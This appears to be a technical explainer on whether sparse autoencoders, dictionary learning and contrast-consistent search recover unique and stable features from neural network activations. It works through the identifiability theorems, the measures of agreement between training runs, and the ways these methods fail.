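# Do unsupervised methods recover unique and stable features from neural network activations?

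## What it means to recover features, and how recovery can fail

At each layer, a neural network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of its input, such as a token (a word or part of a word) in a language model or an image patch in a vision model. In the smallest GPT-2 model, an activation has 768 entries. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks from their internals, want to use activations to identify what the network represents about a token, for instance that it names a country. Individual entries rarely reveal this, because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

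Unsupervised methods look for better units without using labels. They take in millions of activations and return a set of directions, each meant to represent one thing. The most common method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), starts from random weights and improves them step by step. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. A researcher who has trained a single SAE therefore cannot tell whether a feature belongs to the network or only to that training run.

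### Activations as sparse sums of directions

Methods for recovering features assume that networks represent them linearly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. In symbols, x = Az, where x is the activation, the columns of the matrix A are the feature directions, and z lists the strengths. Most entries of z are zero, since any one token has few of the many possible properties. For the token "Canada", the nonzero entries might stand for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the map from strengths to activation has to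 be linear. The best-known evidence for this assumption comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

There may well be more features than dimensions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit a great many nearly perpendicular ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the standard result that if the cosine between any two directions may be as large as ε, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially in ε²d. Elhage and colleagues call the use of this extra room superposition. It causes interference between features. For example, if five features are arranged in a plane as a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72° apart. When two neighbours are active at strength 1, reading along the direction of either one gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1. A network can tolerate that error if features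 are rarely active together. In toy experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

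Under suitable conditions, sparsity also leaves only one possible A. Without some restriction on z, the directions for "cat" and "car" explain the data no better than the directions "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", because Az equals (AM)(M⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix M. Sparsity favours the first pair because its strengths are mostly zero, whereas both mixed directions are needed to represent every cat and every car.

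None of this guarantees that a trained network has a true A. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes a version of the hypothesis in which some features span several dimensions, and no single direction within such a feature is privileged. Even where the linear model holds, nobody knows a real network's features in advance, so researchers judge recovered features indirectly, for example by how well a verbal description predicts when a feature is active. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the troubling result that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations. Direct tests use synthetic data, where the experimenter chooses A and z and can compare the recovered features with them. I will call the chosen directions,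 and their presumed counterparts in real networks, ground-truth features.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small two-layer network trained to reconstruct activations from a sparse code. The encoder computes the code u = σ(Ex + b), and the decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Du + c. E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of u is a latent. Its decoder vector, the matching column of D, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The decoder vectors together form the dictionary, and the support of a code is the set of nonzero latents. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, had 32,768 latents.

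Two recipes for sparsity matter most. In the older one, σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + …),

averaged over the data. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for the total strength of the code, and λ sets the price. The TopK SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of the code for each input, sets the others to zero, and minimises reconstruction error alone. The ReLU recipe thus leaves the number of active latents to vary with the input and shrinks their strengths as a side effect. TopK fixes the number in advance, so someone has to choose k.

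Some differences between two trained SAEs are harmless. Latents have no natural order, so shuffling them (rows of E, entries of b and columns of D together) doesn't change the output. With a ReLU, doubling a latent's strength and halving its decoder vector doesn't change the output either. Paulo and Belrose note that the standard training recipe prevents this rescaling by holding decoder vectors at length one. Otherwise, training could keep reducing the L1 penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors. In classical dictionary learning, where strengths may be negative, a direction and its opposite are interchangeable. ReLU and TopK strengths are normally nonnegative, so a latent for d cannot replace a latent for −d, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, report that trained dictionaries often contain both. A dictionary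 is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine it up to these harmless changes.

### Three kinds of failure

When an SAE learns directions that differ from the ground truth by more than order, sign or scale, the cause may be a tie, in which several dictionaries reach the same lowest loss. Take two perpendicular features in a plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let both be active on every input with strengths between 1 and 2. The data fill a square with opposite corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2). An SAE with two latents, both allowed to be active at once, can reconstruct every point equally well from the true directions or from (2, 1) and (1, 2), rescaled to length one. The second pair works because every point in the square is a nonnegative weighted sum of those two directions. More data of the same kind or longer training would not help, because the two features would still never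 appear separately.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that ties can occur even when features appear alone. They study a simplified loss that counts only inputs with one active feature. This loss is zero exactly when each feature direction, given as input by itself, is reconstructed perfectly, and many combinations of encoder and decoder meet that condition. In one of their synthetic cases, with four ground-truth features, the loss is close to zero although every learned direction points away from the true ones. The result depends on how strict the sparsity constraint is. Their condition allows several latents to reconstruct one feature together. If only one latent could be active per input, its decoder vector would have to lie along the feature, and the misaligned dictionary would have a higher loss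 than the true one.

Training can also stop too early at a spurious minimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss even though a lower loss exists elsewhere. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, at most one of which can be active per input. The encoder of latent 1 responds to both features with strength 1, and its decoder vector is (½, ½). Latent 2 never activates. The SAE therefore reconstructs each feature on its own as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½, for a total of 1. A correct SAE would have zero error, but the gradient of the loss is zero here for both the encoder and the decoder. Latent 2 is a dead latent. It contributes to no reconstruction, so training on the reconstruction loss doesn't change it. Whether a run gets stuck at such a minimum depends on where it starts.

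The third possibility is that training succeeds, but the dictionary with the lowest loss is the wrong one. A better optimiser would then find the wrong dictionary more reliably. Suppose half of the inputs contain feature 1 alone and the other half contain features 1 and 2 together, where both features have strength 1 and are perpendicular. Each input may use only one active latent. An SAE with the true directions reconstructs the first half perfectly, but has to leave out one of the two features on each input in the second half, for a squared error of 1. A dictionary containing feature 1 and the sum of features 1 and 2 reconstructs every input perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the effect in synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, using an SAE limited to an average of 5 active latents per input. The trained SAE reached a mean squared error of 2.73 with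 latents that mixed features together, while an SAE they built by hand from the true features, under the same limit, had an error of 4.88.

Breaking a tie requires richer data or a further assumption, avoiding a spurious minimum requires better training, and correcting a misplaced optimum requires a different objective or a different k. The three failures also have different effects when training is repeated. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE trained on all the activations and one trained on a random fraction of them converge to the same directions, up to order, as the data grow. The proof assumes four conditions: both runs use the same objective, both samples are large enough for the measured loss to approach the loss on the whole population, training approaches the lowest loss, and all solutions with the lowest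 loss share one set of directions. A tie violates the fourth condition and a spurious minimum violates the third. A misplaced optimum violates none of them, so both runs can converge to the same wrong features.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

We therefore need to ask separately whether independent runs return the same dictionary and whether that dictionary matches the ground truth. Only the first question can be answered directly for a real network. In their paper *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) urge the field to make consistency between runs a standard test. To measure both consistency and agreement with the ground truth, they pair the vectors of two dictionaries one to one and average the absolute cosine over the pairs. They call this average the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), and label it PW-MCC when both dictionaries come from training and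 GT-MCC when one is the ground truth.

A method can guarantee recovery only if its runs agree with each other. Suppose every run found each true direction to within a cosine of 0.95, an angle of about 18°. Two runs could then differ by at most about 36° on any feature, so the cosine between their directions would be at least 0.8. Nelson and colleagues use this reasoning when they define identifiability through repeated runs. If the runs disagree, they cannot all be right, though one might still be right by luck.

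The argument also depends on the dictionary having no spare latents. In one synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features. The match with the true features (GT-MCC) was 0.95, but agreement between runs (PW-MCC) was only 0.77. GT-MCC averages over just 80 pairs, one for each true feature, while PW-MCC pairs all 160 latents, including surplus ones that can differ freely between runs. Low agreement between runs of an oversized dictionary therefore does not prove that true features are missing.

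The converse inference, from agreement to correctness, is even weaker. In the example with the blend, every perfectly trained SAE finds the same two directions, and one of them is wrong. Song and colleagues still recommend using PW-MCC on real networks in place of a comparison with the true features, because it rose together with the score for matching the true features in their synthetic tests. For the TopK SAEs in their main tests, they set k to the true number of active features, which removes the most obvious reason a perfectly trained SAE would learn wrong features. They report that both scores drop when k is much too large or too small, so a bad setting may show up as disagreement, but it doesn't have to.

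Agreement can also come from a shared starting point, so it counts as evidence only if the random starts are independent. Paulo and Belrose mention a concurrent study that matched latents between SAEs from adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The team that trained those SAEs later told Paulo and Belrose that all of them had started from the same random seed, which probably helped the matching.

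### Measuring agreement

The basic measure is the cosine similarity between two decoder vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The simplest way to compare whole dictionaries is the mean maximum cosine, which finds the largest cosine each latent in run A has with any latent in run B, then averages these values. This can match several latents in A to the same latent in B. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and chooses the pairing with the largest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently, and papers often name the method after it.

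A case with three latents shows the difference. Let the decoder vectors of run B be perpendicular, and let run A have these cosines with them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The nearest neighbours of A1, A2 and A3 are B1, B1 and B3, with a mean cosine of 0.93, leaving B2 unmatched. The best one-to-one matching pairs A2 with B2, which lowers the mean to 0.87. Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on which run the search starts from. Starting from B, the maximum cosines are 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0, which also average 0.87. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages over the two directions for this reason.

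The choice of matching rule has mattered little in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbours. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the sets of latents matched under each rule and found an overlap (the size of the intersection divided by that of the union) of 0.978.

Counting matches requires a cut-off, usually a cosine of 0.7, but papers apply it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues require 0.7 between decoder vectors only. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if one-to-one matching picks the same partner on the encoder weights and on the decoder vectors, and both cosines reach 0.7. The cosine requirement matters because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, the two matchings can pick the same partner even when the cosines are mediocre. Song and colleagues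 take absolute values, which counts a direction and its opposite as a match even though a ReLU SAE treats them as different latents. Percentages of "shared features" from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. These rules use only weights, while *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also checks whether matched latents have similar strengths on the same inputs, which a match between their vectors does not guarantee.

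A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, and two random directions in high-dimensional space are very unlikely to be that close. In 768 dimensions, their cosine has a typical size of 1/√768, or 0.036. Even the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given vector would typically reach only about 0.14. Chance matches become a concern when decoder vectors lie mostly in a few dimensions, since the typical cosine is 0.32 in a ten-dimensional subspace and 0.71 in a plane. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of latents that recurred in nearly all runs fell for every type of SAE they tried, but the ranking of the types did not change.

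So a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be an accident, but the two vectors can still differ a lot. At that threshold, one vector accounts for only 49% of the squared length of the other. The wrong directions in the tied example above, (2, 1) and (1, 2), have a cosine of 0.89 with their nearest true features and would pass easily. Even a latent that blends two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it counts as a match for either. A stricter test is possible when the true features are known. Tang and colleagues require a cosine of 0.95 on their synthetic benchmark, which rejects both the blend and the tied directions.

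## When sparse data have only one dictionary

Az = (AQ)(Q⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix Q, so a method can identify the true A only by assuming something about the strengths that holds for z but not for Q⁻¹z. One such assumption is that the strengths are statistically independent, which works for many distributions but not for the Gaussian (the bell curve).

### Independence and rotation

Suppose two features have independent strengths z₁ and z₂, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the points doesn't change their distribution. For example, the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and Gaussian. So for any rotation Q, the dictionaries A and AQ produce data with the same distribution, and no amount of data is enough to tell them apart.

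Now let both strengths be uniform between −1 and 1. The points fill a square, which a 45° turn changes into a diamond. When one mixture, (z₁ + z₂)/√2, is near its maximum of √2, the other, (z₁ − z₂)/√2, has to be near 0. The mixtures are uncorrelated but not independent, so a test for independence can tell them apart from the true strengths. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore searches for directions whose strengths are independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that with a linear map and non-Gaussian sources, this recovers the true directions up to order and scale. Standard ICA allows at most as many sources as dimensions, which rules out superposition. It also assumes that the sources are independent, and features such as "country" and "North America" are not.

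Linearity matters here as much as the shape of the distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied methods that look for the separate factors behind an image, such as an object's position, and that allow any nonlinear map from factors to image. Their theorem covers any vector z of two or more independent factors with a joint density. For any such z, infinitely many invertible maps f leave the distribution of z unchanged, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. One can build such an f by converting each factor into a standard Gaussian variable through its cumulative distribution, rotating the result, and converting back. The rotation ambiguity thus returns even for the uniform square. If a decoder g turns z into images, the decoder that undoes f and then applies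 g turns f(z) into the same images, so a method given only images cannot determine which factors are the real ones.

In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image data sets with 50 random seeds per setting. Seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They conclude that unsupervised recovery needs assumptions about both the model and the data. SAEs assume a linear decoder and sparse strengths. The paper's theorem does not cover exactly sparse strengths, because a variable that equals zero on most inputs has no density.

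### Sparse codes for a known dictionary

A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) consider the case with as many features as dimensions. They show that if k is smaller than the number of features, the only invertible matrices that keep every k-sparse vector k-sparse are those that reorder and rescale the entries. When k = 1, for example, each feature must map to a multiple of a single feature, and no two can map to multiples of the same one because the matrix is invertible.

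When there are more features than dimensions, one activation can have several codes even when A is fixed. Each activation has at most one k-sparse code if every 2k columns of A are linearly independent, which is called the spark condition. If Az = Az′ for two k-sparse codes, then A(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, and any 2k columns are independent, z must equal z′. The condition is also necessary if strengths may have either sign. If some 2k columns are dependent, moving half of the terms in the dependency to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

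The name comes from Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, who call the smallest number of linearly dependent columns the spark of a matrix. The condition for k-sparse codes is thus that the spark exceeds 2k. Four vectors in a plane show how it fails:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), d₄ = (0.8, 0.6).

No two of the vectors are parallel, but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. That is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2. The point (1.4, 1.4) equals both 1.4d₁ + 1.4d₂ and d₃ + d₄. Both codes are exact and use two vectors with positive strengths, but they share no vectors. A third such code is 0.35d₁ + 1.75d₃. The loss of a TopK SAE with k = 2 is the same for all three. An L1 penalty would favour d₃ + d₄, whose strengths add up to 2, compared with 2.8 for 1.4d₁ + 1.4d₂, whether or not d₃ and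 d₄ actually produced the point.

Codes can stay unique at much larger k in high-dimensional space. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that a matrix with n rows and random Gaussian entries has spark n + 1 with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, a random dictionary of any size therefore gives unique codes up to k = 384. Trained dictionaries are not random, though, and one that contains both d and −d has spark 2. Even with nonnegative strengths, its codes are not unique once k reaches 2, because the point d can be written as 1·d or as 2·d + 1·(−d).

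Deciding whether a given dictionary meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A faster test uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two columns. If p unit vectors are linearly dependent, one of them is a combination of the others with coefficients of size at most 1. Taking the inner product of that vector with itself gives 1 ≤ (p − 1)μ, so every set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ columns must be independent. To certify k = 32 this way, μ would have to be below 1/63, or about 0.016. Even two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a larger absolute cosine than that, so the test is useless at this scale.

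Independence is also too weak a requirement when reconstruction is inexact. Take two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.98. They are independent, but the codes (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give points only 0.1 apart, although the codes themselves differ by 0.71. The restricted isometry property is the classical remedy. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse z up to a chosen number of nonzero entries, with δ below 1. To compare two k-sparse codes, it has to hold for 2k entries, since that is how many their difference can have. Only the lower half is needed for uniqueness. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse v, with γ a positive constant. Two k-sparse codes whose reconstructions differ by ε then differ by at most ε/γ. In the example with cosine 0.98, γ is at most 0.14, so errors can grow sevenfold.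 Verifying the property means checking every possible combination of columns, and Nelson and colleagues therefore relax it to combinations that occur in the data.

### Recovering an unknown dictionary

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, a problem the classical theorems treat geometrically. An activation with k active features lies in the k-dimensional subspace that those features span. With three features in three-dimensional space, two of them active at a time, the data lie in three planes through the origin. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 along the line of feature 1. Finding the three planes is therefore enough to recover the features, unless another dictionary has three different planes that also cover all the data.

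Enough data rule out such a rival. Suppose one true plane contains four points in different directions. The rival has only three planes, so one of them must contain at least two of these points. Two different planes through the origin share only a line, so that rival plane must be the true plane. With only three points, each could lie in a different rival plane. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2019) gives an example with nine points, three in each true plane, that a second dictionary fits equally well. The example disproves an earlier published theorem. But its points are carefully placed, and points that fall at random in the three planes have zero probability of forming such a pattern.

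Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved the first general theorem of this kind. As Cohen and Gillis restate it, A must satisfy the spark condition, and the span of every k columns must contain at least k + 1 data points, any k of which are linearly independent. No other k-dimensional subspace may contain k + 1 data points. The dictionary and codes are then unique up to order and scale. The last condition rules out the accidental subspaces that a different dictionary would need. Cohen and Gillis object that it more or less assumes uniqueness from the start, though they agree that it is not restrictive in practice.

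Hillar and Sommer let the rival to the true dictionary A be any dictionary B of the same size that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes. Let m be the number of features and C(m, k) the number of possible supports, or ways to choose k features. Their proof places k·C(m, k) data points on each true support, with any k of them linearly independent. Because the rival has only C(m, k) supports, at least k of these points must share one in its codes. Those k points span the true support's subspace and lie in the rival support's subspace, which has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are equal. This pairs every k-feature subspace of A with one of B. By the spark condition, two subspaces that share k − 1 features intersect in exactly the span of those features, so the same pairing holds for k − 1. Repeating this step brings the dimension down to 1, where the pairing matches the line of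 each feature in A with the line of a feature in B.

The fixed set of codes in this theorem works for every A that satisfies the spark condition. If we fix A first and then draw the strengths at random, k + 1 points per support are enough with probability 1. In that case, nine random points can replace the nine carefully placed ones for the three planes.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which they halved the dimension of 16 × 16 patches of natural images with a random matrix, then ran dictionary learning on the result. The learned directions looked like noise. But when they correlated the learned codes with the original patches, they obtained the same localised, wave-like patterns that dictionary learning finds on uncompressed images. Dictionary learning had recovered the codes despite the compression, as the theorem would predict if its assumptions hold.

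### Noise and missing combinations

These results assume exact reconstruction. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends them to noisy data. If a rival dictionary reconstructs every noiseless point Az to within ε, each of its directions lies within Cε of a true direction after reordering and rescaling. The constant C depends on the dictionary and the data, and it grows when the subspaces of different supports meet at small angles or when the points on one support are nearly linearly dependent.

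The theorem holds only when the error tolerance ε is below a threshold. For example, suppose the features are perpendicular unit vectors and each appears alone with strength 1. Another dictionary can replace features 1 and 2 with the single vector halfway between them, which gives an error of 0.71 on each of the two affected points. Once ε reaches 0.71, this dictionary also fits the data within the tolerance, so we can't rule it out.

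Garfinkle and Hillar also drop the requirement that every combination of k features appear. Instead, for every feature i, the supports containing i must have only i in common, and each feature must appear in the same number of supports. If the features are arranged in a circle, the supports can be all runs of k neighbours. With k = 3, feature 3 belongs to {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, whose only common member is 3. This takes only m supports. A square grid needs even fewer. For 1,024 features in a 32 × 32 grid, the 32 rows and 32 columns are enough. The spark condition also weakens, since only columns from the union of two occurring supports have to be independent.

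The proof still needs more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) points on each true support, because the rival dictionary may use any of its C(m, k) supports. The table compares the total number of points for the three planes and for an SAE-sized dictionary.

| Theorem | Supports in the data | Sufficient number of points | m = 3, k = 2 | m = 32,768, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | all | (k + 1)·C(m, k) | 9 | 4 × 10¹¹⁰ |
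| Hillar and Sommer, fixed codes | all | k·C(m, k)² | 18 | 4 × 10²¹⁹ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random strengths | all | (k + 1)·C(m, k) | 9 | 4 × 10¹¹⁰ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | m runs of neighbours | m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m | 12 | 10¹¹⁵ |

### Do the theorems apply to sparse autoencoders?

A dictionary of 32,768 features with k = 32 has about 10¹⁰⁹ possible supports. Nelson and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 512 million tokens. A data set of that size would lack nearly all the supports, and most of those present would probably appear only once. No SAE will ever be trained on the sample sizes in the table. But those sizes are sufficient, and nobody has shown that they are necessary. In simulations with small collections of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the chance of success came close to 1 with a small fraction of the number of samples that guarantees it. They also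 point out that a practical amount of data is enough if k stays fixed as m grows, or if the rival dictionary is also restricted to a limited set of supports.

For dictionaries with no more features than dimensions, Cohen and Gillis remove the combinatorial term. They need on the order of m³/(m − k)² points, which is proportional to m when a fixed share of each code is zero. They need fewer points because they use the features each point lacks. A point that lacks feature j lies in the subspace spanned by the other m − 1 features, so one point with m − k zeros helps to locate m − k such subspaces at once. This doesn't work in superposition, because the other m − 1 features usually span the whole space, so the absence of feature j doesn't restrict where the point can lie. Their result also assumes noiseless data.

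Nelson and colleagues cover dictionaries with more features than dimensions, and they place conditions only on the supports that occur. For every feature i, two inputs drawn at random must have some chance of sharing i and no other feature. For any two features i and j, there must also be some chance that one input contains i, the other contains j, and the two share no feature. Within each support, the strengths must vary freely enough to fill a region. These conditions require far less than seeing all 10¹⁰⁹ combinations, but real features may still violate them. If a "Canada" feature is active only when a "country" feature is active, no two inputs can share "Canada" alone.

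That violation lets two different dictionaries fit the data equally well. Suppose "country" has strength a and "Canada" has strength b. The same activation is the sum of "country" with strength a + b/2 and the direction "Canada minus half of country" with strength b. The second dictionary has the same supports and nonnegative strengths, and it fits every input exactly. If the two true directions are perpendicular, its version of "Canada" has a cosine of 0.89 with the real one. The theorem of Peng and colleagues rules out such alternatives by assuming that the inputs cover every combination of K features, where K is the true maximum number active at once. It also rules out some dictionaries of other sizes.

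Inexact reconstruction is an even more immediate obstacle. On Pythia 160M, with activations scaled to length 1 and k = 40, the TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error of 41% of an activation's length. For features and activations of length 1, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows only errors below 4% at this k, even in the most favourable case. Surplus latents also weaken the theorem's guarantee quickly. If each feature appears in r supports, every extra column in the rival dictionary can remove r − 1 features from the guarantee. For k above 1, r is at least 2, so a dictionary with twice as many columns as true features has no guarantee. SAEs can still do better than the theorem guarantees, as Song and colleagues' oversized SAEs did on synthetic data.

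Even when every assumption holds, the theorems apply only to a dictionary that already reconstructs the data from k-sparse codes. Hillar and Sommer leave open whether training will find one. Dictionary learning is typically a non-convex problem, so training can end at a spurious minimum. Cohen and Gillis note that some specialised algorithms are guaranteed to recover the dictionary under strong assumptions about the codes. Ordinary SAE training is not one of these algorithms. In Tang and colleagues' two-feature example of a stuck SAE, one data point per feature is enough to determine the dictionary, but training can still stop halfway between the two features.

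## A search for one truth direction that many directions satisfy

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a single direction instead of a whole dictionary. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, even when the model's output is false. CCS narrows down the possible answers using the logical constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, whereas SAEs use sparsity. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to satisfy this constraint.

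### How the search works

CCS needs yes-or-no questions but not their answers. Each question becomes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and the language model's activation at the last token represents each text. One text is true and the other false, but they also differ in their last word. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

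A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, then converts each normalised activation x into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b).

Here σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), θ is the direction to be found, and b is an offset. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the outputs for the "Yes" and "No" texts, the loss for one question is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A useless probe that always returns 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence term on the right penalises it. After training, the answer to a question is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and reported the higher accuracy.

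Training starts from a random θ and can produce different probes. Burns and colleagues therefore trained each probe 10 times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which can be computed without labels. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. Probes trained on one dataset usually worked on others too, which suggests that they had not just learned a quirk of one dataset. In another test, a prefix full of absurd answers cut the direct accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. But the prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so their results provide little evidence about whether CCS can resist misleading prompts.

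### Any property of the question can have zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, whether or not it relates to truth. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe's answer to each question is h.

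The table compares a truth probe with a probe for "the question contains a digit". The correct answer to both questions is "Yes".

| Probe | Question | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | (1 + 0 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Truth | Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1 | 0 | (1 + 0 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Digit | Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | (0 + 1 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
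| Digit | Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1 | 0 | (1 + 0 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 |

The digit probe gets the first question wrong with full confidence. Swapping its labels would only move the error to the second question.

A second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any chosen set of questions reverses the answers to those questions without changing the loss, provided the confidence term is slightly corrected. The original term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The corrected term squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 then have a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, as do the reversed outputs, 0.1 and 0.8.

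Both theorems allow the probe to be any function of the text, whereas CCS uses a linear function of the activations. The difference matters if, for example, the activations have a direction for "contains a digit" and nothing else related to digits. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so a probe along this direction gives p⁺ = p⁻ = p. Its loss is (2p − 1)² + p², which is never below 0.2. A lower loss requires a direction that combines the property with the answer, positive for "Yes" when there is a digit and for "No" when there isn't. If the activations take the values +1 and −1 along such a direction, a weight of 5 gives outputs of 0.993 and 0.007 and a loss of about 0.00004. The logistic function never reaches 0 or 1, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it.

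A network may not represent such combinations, but with little data a linear probe may fit them anyway. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that probing datasets often have fewer samples than the activations have dimensions. If the normalised activations are linearly independent, apart from summing to zero within the "Yes" group and within the "No" group, then every property that varies between questions has some θ that fits it, though the fit may fail on new questions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such solution, or that training would find it.

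### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts to see what training finds. They used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe with 50 random seeds and reported every run, not just the one with the lowest loss.

The study compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts these differences into two clusters. An untrained probe with random weights served as the floor, and a probe trained with labels served as the ceiling. The floor is useful because each probe is scored on the better of two labellings, so no probe can score below 50%.

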